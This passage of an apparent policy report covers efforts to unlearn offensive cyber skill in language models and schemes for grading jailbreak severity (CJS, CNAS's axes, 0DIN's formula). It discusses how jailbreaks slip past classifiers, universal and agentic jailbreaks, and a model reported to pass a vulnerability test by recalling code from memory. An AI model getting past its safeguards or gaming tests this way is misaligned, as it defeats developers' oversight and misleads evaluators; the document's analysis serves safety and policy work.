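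*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, REX, for models that have finished their main training. REX needs a network built from many small parts called experts, with a router that picks a few of them for each piece of text. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts used most for hazardous text relative to general text, and weakens the originals. It then trains the copies on hazardous text and the originals on general text, so that hazardous knowledge builds up in the copies and fades elsewhere. The developer then deletes the copies and cleans up what remains with a light round of RMU.

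### What the cyber tests measured

Jin and colleagues compared REX with RMU and eight other unlearning methods on three open-weight models. They then gave the models ordinary fine-tuning, training them further on 250 million tokens (word fragments) of instructions and answers. The table gives the percentage of WMDP's cyber questions each model answered correctly, where guessing would score 25%.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
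|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 58.9 | 50.8 |
| After RMU | 27.5 | 35.7 | 26.8 |
| After RMU, then fine-tuning | 40.6 | 51.2 | 35.7 |
| After REX | 28.2 | 26.3 | 29.4 |
| REX, fine-tuned before deleting the copies | 27.3 | 29.8 | 34.0 |
| REX, fine-tuned after deleting the copies | 35.9 | 35.9 | 35.7 |

RMU brought two of the models' scores close to chance, but much of the knowledge came back even though nobody was trying to restore it. REX's effects lasted better. Its best results come from fine-tuning by the developer while the copies are still in place, because the copies absorb most of the hazardous material and are then removed along with it. Someone who downloads the public model does not have the copies, so the last row is closer to what that person could achieve with the same training. A determined attacker would train on hacking material instead, which would be a harder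 test.

The damage to general ability varied. RMU and REX each lowered scores by less than 3 points on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. REX cut Gemma 4's score on school maths problems from 71.4 to 53.6, though fine-tuning later brought it back to 69.9. When applied to cyber, five of the nine unlearning methods cut at least one general score by more than half in each of the three models.

None of the general tests in the main results involves writing or repairing code, so they don't show whether the models could still do a defender's work. The same experiments on biology give some reason to doubt that they could. When REX removed hazardous biology, the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the lost marks, although they made up only 15 percent of the questions. If removing offensive cyber skill has a similar effect, the loss would be mainly in secure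 programming and debugging, the skills defenders need most.

Roland and colleagues used a test even less like hacking. Their cybersecurity material was 40 million tokens of academic papers on security, networks and operating systems, and they tested how well an 800-million-parameter model could predict more such text. With the modules switched off, the model did about as badly on the removed subjects as models trained on filtered data. It also resisted retraining on a small sample about as well as those models did, whereas retraining mostly reversed a conventional unlearning method.

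GRAM removed the unwanted subjects more fully than filtering did when half of the training text had no labels. Roland and colleagues score a model by the share of the original training that would have produced the same accuracy, so a model that has lost nothing scores 1. On the removed subjects, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85. This is useful for cyber because nobody can label every passage in public code that teaches something about exploits. However, the shared network trained on ordinary code throughout, and a model can be bad at predicting security papers but still good at reading code. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible with any method when the unwanted skill overlaps heavily with skills worth keeping.

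*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) offers some evidence that offensive skill can be removed selectively. It describes training a model to do badly on WMDP's offensive cyber questions while still answering general computing questions. The model's scores on the offensive questions fell greatly, with minimal effect on the others. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to separating attack from the rest of computing, but answering general computing questions does not require a model to find or repair a flaw.

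*Reveal and Release* (2025) reports that unlearning reduced a model's score on a programming test to zero while preserving its ability to solve maths problems. Earlier work had found that the two skills activate overlapping neurons, so such overlap does not always prevent separation. But defenders need a model that can program, so the hard part is to make the much finer separation between offensive and defensive skills within programming.

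### Anthropic's attempt with Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried a selective reduction of this kind in a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. When it released the model in April 2026, a week after announcing Project Glasswing, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The announcement does not describe the method or give the size of the effect.

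Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, according to Anthropic. If hacking skill grows out of coding skill, its cyber scores should have risen too, but they hardly moved on two tests. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the model's system card (the safety and capability report that Anthropic publishes with a model), gives 73 percent on *CyberGym*, against 74 for Opus 4.6, and 96 percent for both models on Cybench, an older benchmark. This rough comparison is consistent with a modest selective reduction in cyber skill.

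Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6, however, in a test of exploit building, the skill a developer would most want to reduce. Anthropic gave each model 250 attempts to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits. Full successes stayed rare, at 0.8 percent for Opus 4.6 and 1.2 percent for Opus 4.7. Partial successes rose from 22.8 percent to 45.2 percent in Mowshowitz's summary, though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 puts the Opus 4.7 figure at 35.2 percent. Without scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained in the ordinary way, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the effort to reduce this skill failed or prevented a larger rise.

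Opus 4.8 followed in late May. It scored 78.8 percent on *CyberGym* and wrote full Firefox exploits in 8.8 percent of attempts. In July, Opus 5 did so in 52.4 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and attributes its skill to general improvement. So a developer cannot prevent a model from learning to build exploits just by not training it to do so. Filtering the training data would be a stricter test because it would also remove the security material in public text.

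In a test on about 830 entry points into open-source programs, Opus 5 found at least a crash on 79.4 percent of them and Mythos 5 on 80 percent, but Opus 5 built only 4 complete exploits to Mythos 5's 13. This gap isn't enough to show the separation developers want, because a complete exploit is harder than a crash. A slightly weaker model would fall behind on exploits first, even if both skills came from the same source. The gap also made little difference in one simulated attack on a company network, where the UK's AI Security Institute found that Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and finished in 8 of 10 attempts.

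### Why biology may be easier to isolate

Much of what makes biology dangerous is specific knowledge, such as how a particular virus behaves or the steps in a laboratory procedure. People learned these facts from experiments, and a model that has never read them cannot easily work them out. The facts also appear in recognisable places and terms, which makes them easier to filter out. Shilov and colleagues used a method related to GRAM to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and restoring the knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as it did after RMU.

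With software, most of what a model needs is in the code it is reading. One example is the flaw in Lunary that let one customer delete another's project. A model that can follow what happens when a customer submits someone else's project number will see the problem even if it has never read about hacking, and it can use the same reasoning to work out which check to add. If a developer damages that reasoning, the model also gets worse at ordinary programming. Attacks on browsers and operating systems also need specialised facts about memory and its protections. Removing those facts might slow an attacker down, but a capable model may recover many of them from source code and by experiment.

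Jin and colleagues' results only partly fit this contrast. Removing cyber knowledge did more damage to the models' other abilities than removing biology knowledge. Five methods wrecked all three models when used on cyber knowledge, and two did when used on biology. One of them, gradient difference, lowered Gemma 4's score to 27 percent on the cyber questions and 29 percent on the biology questions, so it removed about as much knowledge of each subject. The model's maths score fell from 71.4 to 40.5 after the biology removal and to zero after the cyber removal.

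But when a model remained usable after unlearning, less of its cyber knowledge came back than its biology knowledge. RMU lowered Qwen3.5's biology score from 83.2 to 44.1 percent, and ordinary fine-tuning raised it back to 78.3 percent, even though the fine-tuning data left out the life sciences. The most likely explanation is that the original models knew far more of the biology answers, so they had more to recover. The cyber questions also test facts about hacking, which unlearning may remove as easily as any other facts while leaving the ability to reason about code.

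### What a failed attempt would prove

If a model can no longer patch after a developer tries to remove exploit building, that is evidence against the method, training material and model used, but it does not show that separation is impossible. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), the results depended heavily on the choice of text. Unlearning with material from CTFTime, a website about hacking competitions, caused a large drop in general ability, while sets written by a language model did about as well as the expert-chosen sets from WMDP. Someone who had tried only the CTFTime material might have concluded that cyber knowledge cannot be removed without harming general ability.

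Repeated failures with good methods would be stronger evidence, especially if they included models that had never seen the offensive material. Training such models is expensive, and the largest model that Roland and colleagues trained had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have. A convincing test would start with a strong coding model and measure its skill at exploit building, patching and ordinary programming before and after the removal. It would then give an attacker a realistic budget to retrain the model, because the RMU results show that low scores right after removal are not enough.

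Attackers and defenders both need to write proofs of concept, so no method can remove that ability for attackers and keep it for defenders. Offensive and defensive skills could be separated only at the steps after the proof of concept, and even there defenders have some use for exploits. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, objects to unlearning because it takes a skill away from everyone, regardless of who is asking and why.

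Removable modules get around that objection because the developer can keep them in for verified users. When Jin and colleagues left the copied experts in, the fine-tuned models scored 3 to 6 points below the originals on the cyber questions after the same fine-tuning, so verified users would lose little of that knowledge. The developer then has to separate cybersecurity from everything else a model does, which is easier than separating attack from defence. But the public version would lose defensive skill along with offensive skill, so an unverified small company would have a weaker model for fixing its own software.

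## How jailbreaks are graded for severity

### Why "no jailbreak exists" cannot be the test for release

As long as nobody can remove dangerous skills from a strong model, developers have to rely on safeguards to keep attackers from using them. No developer could meet the White House's reported demand in June for safeguards that nobody can bypass. Anthropic called full robustness "probably impossible" when it brought Fable 5 back, and professional model testers have good reasons to agree.

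Jailbreaks can get past classifiers partly because of how classifiers learn. A developer trains a classifier on examples of requests to block and requests to allow, and it learns an approximate boundary between them. CNAS's Ben Hayum points out that better examples make the boundary more accurate, but no trained system generalises perfectly to requests unlike its training examples. The classifier will therefore allow some harmful requests, and attackers can search for them.

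Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, gave a mathematical version of this argument in June 2026. According to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, he proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. His proof builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of rules for proving facts about arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The newsletter explains the result by noting that people can phrase the same request in infinitely many ways, while a filter has only finitely many rules. This explanation is incomplete, because one rule can cover infinitely many phrasings, and a filter that blocks everything has no gaps. The limit matters for the kind of model customers pay for, which has to answer some questions about security and refuse others.

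Testers' results are a better guide to how long a jailbreak takes to find and what it lets through than the knowledge that one must exist. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in a talk that his team had jailbroken every leading model it tested, but that the work was getting much harder. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he credits the companies' engineering for this. In January 2026, testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's defences, although they did find narrower ones. By April, AISI had developed a stronger method of attack and needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

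A more realistic test would be whether anyone has found a serious jailbreak yet, but the result depends on who looked and how hard, so a company could pass by hiring weak testers. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, tried to avoid this problem by measuring what a jailbreak costs. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences that developers already use.

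But GPT-5.6 had done worse against other testers less than three weeks earlier. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune's *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* that a British agency had found universal jailbreaks that unlocked the model's dangerous cyber skills. The agency may have had more time or better access, or OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards in between. FAR.AI's result is still useful for comparing the four models, but it doesn't prove that the two strongest are safe from every attacker.

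Kahn also wrote that these jailbreaks appeared at least as severe as the one that led to export controls on Fable 5. Such comparisons are hard to check without a shared scale, and researchers who report jailbreaks have the same difficulty. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, complains that AI companies listen to reports but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act. He says this happens even to an organisation that developers hire to test their models before release.

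### The four axes of Cyber Jailbreak Severity

Anthropic worked with its Project Glasswing partners on a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), and published it on July 2, 2026. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). It covers only jailbreaks that unblock cyber tasks, so it excludes tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), which Anthropic publishes anyway.

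Graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the range of each axis, and the maximum scores add up to 10.

| Axis | Range | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0–4 | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, that could do severe harm |
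| Breadth | 0–2 | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on several kinds of attack task |
| Ease of weaponization | 0–2 | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | 0–2 | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

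Capability gain counts the most and takes the most judgement. The grader compares what the jailbroken model produces with what an attacker could get anyway from scanners, public collections of exploits or other models. Anthropic also considers whom the output helps, and scores a jailbreak that speeds up professional hackers higher than one that only helps beginners. This is debatable, since many beginners who can each do modest damage might together do more harm than a few faster experts.

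Unreliable output lowers the score for capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists a hundred possible flaws in a program and only five are real, the attacker needs the expertise to test all hundred and pick out the five, which is the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

Ease of weaponization concerns a different kind of expertise, skill at prompting AI models. The grader assumes the attacker already knows the technique and estimates how much more effort a working attack would take. A jailbreak that yields an expert-level browser exploit only after a specialist has spent days prompting the model would score high for capability gain and low for ease. A one-line prompt that produces textbook advice would get the opposite scores.

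Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. It affects more than scale, because an intrusion takes several steps and a broad jailbreak is more likely to help with all of them. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it had sorted jailbreaks more roughly into three groups. Minor jailbreaks unblock only answers that the classifiers block out of caution, narrow harmful ones unblock some specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unblock a whole class of it. CJS separates how dangerous the unblocked behaviour is from how much of it there is, which the three groups combine.

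IT Brief New Zealand reports that discoverability also has a middle level, for techniques that testers could find with ordinary effort. The discoverability score is the most likely to change suddenly. A jailbreak that took months to find may score 0 while only its finder and the developer know about it, and 2 once somebody posts it on a forum.

### How the scores become a grade

Anthropic describes the five levels as exponential, so each is several times more serious than the one below. Adding up scores fits that description if each point stands for a multiplication. Suppose the seriousness of a jailbreak is roughly the product of four factors, one for each axis:

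seriousness ≈ gain × breadth × ease × availability

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(seriousness) ≈ log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(availability)

Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit." On a logarithmic scale, an extra point on any axis would multiply the seriousness by about the same amount, but Anthropic does not claim the scores are that regular and has not tied a point to any measured amount of harm. The levels therefore rank jailbreaks by severity but don't show how much more damage a CJS-4 does than a CJS-3.

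The formula also helps explain the draft's most important rule, which is that scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 if capability gain is zero. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is harmless, however famous or easy it is, so its severity should be zero. Multiplication gives that result automatically, because one zero factor makes the whole product zero. With addition, a well-known trick that gets a model to repeat what every scanner already finds could still score 6 of the 10 points from the other three axes if there were no stopping rule.

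新智元 applies this rule to the bypass that Amazon found in June and concludes that it would have been graded CJS-0, so Anthropic would never have needed to take Fable 5 offline. That follows if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. Officials who doubted this finding would have disputed the first-axis score on the same grounds. A jailbreak's grade can also change over time. One of Anthropic's examples drops to CJS-0 once ordinary tools can match the jailbroken model.

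The difference between 0 and 1 for capability gain therefore matters far more than any other single point on the scale. A jailbreak that is broad, easy and public totals 7 if the grader thinks it gives attackers a little extra help, but is CJS-0 if the grader thinks it gives them none. To choose between the two, the grader must judge whether some other tool is good enough to count as equivalent.

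Adding up the scores can also produce an odd ranking. That broad, easy and public jailbreak gets 7 points for giving a little help with many tasks. A secret, laborious technique that produces one devastating exploit might get only 4, all for capability gain, even though a power grid operator could reasonably fear it more.

Anthropic leaves such cases to judgement. The level that comes from the sum is a floor, and graders may raise it but never lower it. The draft gives three example reasons for raising it:

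- A single output is serious enough to demand a response by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. This applies even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no quick remedy, because the jailbreak exploits something fundamental about the model.
- The jailbreak combines with other known but unfixed ones, and the combination is much more dangerous than any of them alone.

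Allowing changes in only one direction makes it harder for a company to lower an embarrassing grade after scoring, but the company can still score the axes leniently. Anthropic reviews the jailbreaks that researchers submit through its programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, so a researcher who disagrees with its score for capability gain is in the position that Gleave describes. The stopping rule and the third reason may also conflict. If graders apply the rule strictly, two jailbreaks that each add nothing alone will both be CJS-0, and it is unclear how anyone would then grade the danger of using them together.

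### CNAS's axes and what depth adds

Hayum published a different set of axes on June 26, a few days before Anthropic outlined its own. He wrote for the government, and his plan would have the National Security Agency and CAISI run a permanent office for jailbreak reports. Its staff would reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity and decide what the public could safely know. Such an office would have been useful in June, when the public had to choose between Anthropic's tests and officials' assurances.

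The staff would judge severity on four axes, which have no numerical scores and apply to any dangerous subject:

- Universality is how widely the jailbreak works. It may work for one prompt, for many prompts in one field such as hacking, or across several fields.
- Depth is how long the jailbreak keeps working. It may hold for a single exchange, for a longer conversation, or for extended work by an agent.
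- Unlocks are what the jailbreak gets out of the model, from mild or already available material to help with severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. At one end only a single sophisticated team can do so, and at the other someone has published the prompt itself.

Three of these are close but not exact matches for criteria in CJS. Unlocks correspond to capability gain, universality to breadth, and diffusion mostly to discoverability. For example, a jailbreak that opened up every kind of hacking and nothing else could get the top score for breadth in CJS, but it would only reach the middle of CNAS's range for universality because it doesn't extend to subjects such as biology. Diffusion also distinguishes between publishing a technique, which readers still need some skill to use, and publishing a prompt, which they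 can copy and paste.

CJS has no separate axis for depth, though it might deserve one. Suppose an attacker wants to break into a company's file server. If the jailbreak holds for a single exchange, the attacker can get one answer, perhaps an explanation of a likely flaw, and has to do the rest alone. If it holds for a long conversation, the attacker can report what went wrong and get corrections. If it holds while the model works as an agent, the attacker can hand over the job, and the model will run the tools, read the results and decide what to try next, perhaps for hours. The same knowledge is much more useful to a criminal in the last case, especially one who couldn't have followed the model's instructions.

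Depth is also harder to achieve because safeguards can intervene at every step. If each step independently gets through with probability p, the chance of getting through all n steps is pⁿ.

| Chance of passing one step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |

Under these assumptions, a jailbreak that works 95 times out of 100 in a single exchange would nearly always fail during a long piece of work. Real attacks don't follow the formula closely. A prompt that gets past a classifier once will often do so again, which makes long runs easier than the table indicates, and a blocked agent may find another way to continue. But long runs also give the company's staff more to notice. The calculation still shows why a tester can't infer depth from success in short exchanges and has to measure it separately.

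Depth can change quickly too. AISI extended its Fable 5 jailbreak from single exchanges to agentic work within days, so an initial grade would soon have been out of date. On CNAS's axes, this would be a move from the lowest level of depth to the highest.

Under CJS, two careful graders could count the same increase in depth three times or not at all. A finished exploit is more useful than advice, which could raise the score for capability gain. Covering more steps of an attack could raise breadth, and ease of weaponization goes up when the model does more of the work. But a grader could also decide that the technique still takes skilled prompting and applies to the same tasks as before, and leave all three scores unchanged.

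A related problem is that "universal" has two meanings. Hayum uses it for a jailbreak that works on many different requests. Davies uses it for one that lets people carry out harmful processes that need many interactions with the model, so Davies's meaning also includes depth. A jailbreak that works for any single question but fails in long conversations is universal in Hayum's sense but perhaps not in Davies's. When a company announces that testers found no universal jailbreak, readers need to know which meaning it is using.

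### 0DIN's formula and the industry's framework

An earlier scheme by 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, puts more weight on how many models are affected. The *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F)

V is the share of tested developers whose models the technique breaks, and M is the share of tested models it breaks. R is the share of tested subjects on which it works, and F is the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a technique works on models from 3 of 5 developers, on 7 of 10 models and on 2 of 3 subjects, with an average quality of 0.8. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95.

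Much of this scheme is counting, so two people who run the same tests should get similar results. The number of models a technique works on is useful to know, and CJS has no axis for it. If one technique works on every company's models, a fix by a single company won't stop attackers.

0DIN compares the output with a correct answer, whereas CJS compares it with what attackers can already get. A jailbreak scores well in 0DIN's scheme if the model gives accurate and complete answers, even if the same answers are in a library. One of the five standard tests is to make a model reproduce the opening of the first Harry Potter book. The others concern drugs and chemical or biological weapons, and none concerns hacking. Because the comparison covers 5 developers and 31 models, a technique that breaks only one model can't score more than about 6.5, however dangerous that model is. The scheme suits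 0DIN's purpose of ranking techniques and deciding which to buy, but it would have been little help to officials worried about one unusually capable model.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Security teams have long used CVSS to score software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum's criteria closely resemble the first three axes of CJS, and Anthropic had also named CVSS as a model for its own proposal.

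The Frontier Model Forum's backing could make a shared grade more useful. Its member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. A common scale would help a company receiving a report decide how soon to test its own models.

It does less for the scale's independence. The newsletter Resilient Cyber had warned in response to Anthropic's proposal that people would distrust a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades. FIRST, the body that maintains CVSS, has more than 500 member organisations by comparison. The newsletter suggested handing the work to an outside group such as OWASP, a non-profit for software security. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws in general, including corrupted training data and misbehaving agents. The newsletter's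 author has a stake in the suggestion as a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives in the project, but unlike an industry body, it includes government agencies and universities too.

### One jailbreak on both scales

Suppose a hired team spends three weeks attacking a strong public model and finds a jailbreak that makes it write exploits for known browser flaws. About a third of the exploits work, and only an expert can tell which. Other available models can rarely write such exploits. The jailbreak doesn't help with other attack tasks, such as writing malware or hiding an intrusion. A skilled user needs several attempts to get it to work. It works in long conversations but fails when the model acts as an agent. The team tells only the developer.

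| What the grader considers | CJS score | Position on CNAS's axes |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Capability gain: 3 of 4 | Unlocks: serious help, mostly unavailable elsewhere |
| How widely it works | Breadth: 1 of 2 | Universality: many prompts in one field |
| How long it holds | No separate axis | Depth: a long conversation |
| How much effort it takes | Ease of weaponization: 1 of 2 | Partly covered by diffusion |
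| Who can obtain it | Discoverability: 0 of 2 | Diffusion: one sophisticated team |
| Result | 5 of 10 | Four separate judgements |

Another grader could defend slightly different scores. Capability gain could get a 4 because the output speeds up experts, but most of the exploits fail, so 3 seems fairer. A grader who thought that sorting working exploits from failed ones was most of the work might give 2. Breadth gets 1 because the technique works on many flaws but for only one kind of task.

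If someone posts the prompt online, discoverability goes from 0 to 2 and the total from 5 to 7. On CNAS's axes, diffusion moves from one end of the range to the other. Both ratings change because many more people can now ask the model for the same exploits.

Suppose instead that the prompt stays secret and the team gets the jailbreak to work with agents. The model now tests its own exploits and discards the ones that fail, so CNAS's depth rises to its highest level. In CJS, a grader might raise capability gain to 4, because an attacker no longer needs an expert to sort the output, and ease to 2, because the model carries out most of the steps. That would also bring the total to 7, but the two cases call for different responses. The developer has to block the public prompt before strangers use it. It has some time to work on a more thorough fix for the secret one, although the eventual attack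 would be worse. CNAS shows this difference because it keeps its four judgements separate, while CJS's total hides it unless the grader also publishes the score for each axis.

Finally, the original jailbreak might produce a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a browser that billions of people use. The total could stay at 5 because the technique is no broader or easier than before, but Anthropic's graders may raise the level in such a case. The change would fall under unlocks on CNAS's axes.

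### What follows from a high grade

In all of these variations, the grade describes a way past the safeguards and what an attacker could do with it. Neither scheme includes a rule for when a developer must withdraw the model. Anthropic has said that it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and that a team will watch for reports around the clock. Its example of this class is a jailbreak being used to devastate power grids or banks. That example depends partly on what attackers are doing, which none of the four axes measures.

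Hayum says a developer could respond by fixing the one jailbreak, overhauling its safeguards, restricting the model to users who prove their identity, or withdrawing it from public access. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their defences, the only one of these steps that would still help if attackers had a similar model from somewhere else. He says that higher risk calls for a stronger and faster response, but he doesn't specify which response each combination of universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion calls for. Officials using his axes in June would have had a clearer description of Amazon's finding, but would still have had to decide for themselves whether to act.

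They could add a rule, for instance that a developer must take a model offline until it fixes any CJS-4 jailbreak. Security agencies have tried something like this with ordinary software. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the US government for years based repair deadlines mainly on CVSS scores. The scores didn't reflect whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer was exposed to the internet. The newsletter cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced those deadlines with a decision procedure that accounts for such circumstances.

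A rule based on CJS alone would have a similar gap, because none of the four CJS axes covers what the jailbroken model has permission to do. Resilient Cyber gives the example of one technique that works on both a customer service chatbot and an agent that can change a company's live systems without asking anyone. A mistake by the chatbot might embarrass the company, while a mistake by the agent could shut the company down.

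## Why severity grades shift and why graders disagree

A jailbreak's severity grade can fall even if no one fixes the jailbreak. Capability gain, the most heavily weighted axis in Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), compares a jailbroken model with a baseline of other tools an attacker could use, and those tools keep improving.

### The same behaviour in 2021 and today

Anthropic explains this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging component used by a huge number of Java programs. It let outsiders run their own code on other people's servers, and companies rushed to fix it when it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines three cases in which a jailbroken AI model does the same thing: it finds Log4Shell. In two, the date is December 2021 and no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the jailbreak is serious. In the third, the date is today and every scanner detects the flaw,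 so capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the grade is CJS-0.

Log4Shell is as severe a flaw as it was in 2021. Its CVSS score is still 10 out of 10, because that score describes the flaw and not the tools around it. But it makes sense for the jailbreak grade to fall, because defenders have had years to install the patch and a model that refused to look for Log4Shell would not deprive attackers of anything.

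The baseline also affects which requests need a jailbreak. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. It treats searches those models could do as low-risk, although it still blocks many of them out of caution. A search can therefore go from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model.

### Anthropic's test of weaker models

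Anthropic used the same reasoning in its defence in June. It gave the tasks in Amazon's report to less capable models, and says many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also demonstrated how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic lists eight that did, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

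The design of Fable 5 strengthens this argument, because when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. A perfect classifier would have passed Amazon's requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws, and only Opus 4.8's own safeguards could have stopped it from doing so.

Still, Anthropic's account of the test doesn't name Haiku 4.5 among the models that found the vulnerabilities, and writing a demonstration for a known flaw is easier than finding the flaw. It also doesn't give success rates or explain how much help the models got. A model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts, among dozens of false alarms, is much less useful than one that finds it straight away. Anthropic's rules assign a lower capability gain to a jailbreak with unreliable output, so graders should judge the baseline by the same standard.

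A model can also be weaker than another at one kind of hacking but not at a different kind. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testers at CAISI, compared several models on two benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent to GPT-5.5's 41 at building exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. On a set of 285 hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 did at least as well, scoring 71 percent to Mythos Preview's 66. If a jailbreak had exposed all of Mythos Preview's skill, a grader who used the exploit benchmark would have found a large capability gain over GPT-5.5, while one who used the puzzles would have found none.

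Graders also have to decide whether a rival model counts as available if its safeguards would block the task. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of the closed models for these comparisons, which an ordinary attacker can't do. If such models count, every company can excuse a jailbreak of its own model by pointing to competitors' models that an attacker would also have to jailbreak. The CJS draft includes "comparable publicly deployed resources" in the baseline but doesn't specify whether these include models whose safeguards would block the task.

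Test results can overstate what the baseline models can do, too. The evaluation company Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. The same model might do worse on a company's private code, which it has never seen, and a jailbreak that helped with such code would then deserve a higher grade than the test suggests. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on remembered code, so the error can affect either side of the comparison.

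### When attackers catch up

A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell drops to CJS-0 because defenders already know how to detect and patch that vulnerability. A grade can also fall because attackers can already do what the jailbreak enables, in which case the lower grade doesn't mean the danger has fallen.

Severity grades shift mainly because open-weight models catch up with closed ones. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 scored as well in October 2026 as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The delay varies by skill. When AISI tested the earlier GLM-5.2, it matched closed models that were four months older on short hacking tasks and almost seven months older on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests. Two careful graders could therefore disagree by months about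 when jailbreaking a closed model stops giving attackers anything they couldn't get from an open-weight one.

The models in the June dispute now fit this pattern. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well as Mythos 5, although neither completed the hardest network. Moonshot published the weights in November, five months after the US government restricted Mythos 5 partly because it feared foreign intelligence services would get the model.

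Suppose a secret jailbreak of a closed model gives 20 attackers a new skill in June. By December, an open-weight model offers the same skill to 2,000 attackers, including those 20.

| | June | December |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers with the skill | 20 | 2,000 |
| Attackers who have it only because of the jailbreak | 20 | 0 |
| Capability gain | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Grade | High enough to demand a response | CJS-0 |

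The jailbreak's grade has fallen to zero while a hundred times as many attackers have the skill. Whether the damage also rises depends on defenders, who in this example would need to have removed 99 percent of the openings to offset the increase in attackers.

Attackers already have little trouble getting such help. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. CAISI, which has no product to sell, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused on ten exploit-building tasks. Cost is not much of a barrier either, as AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

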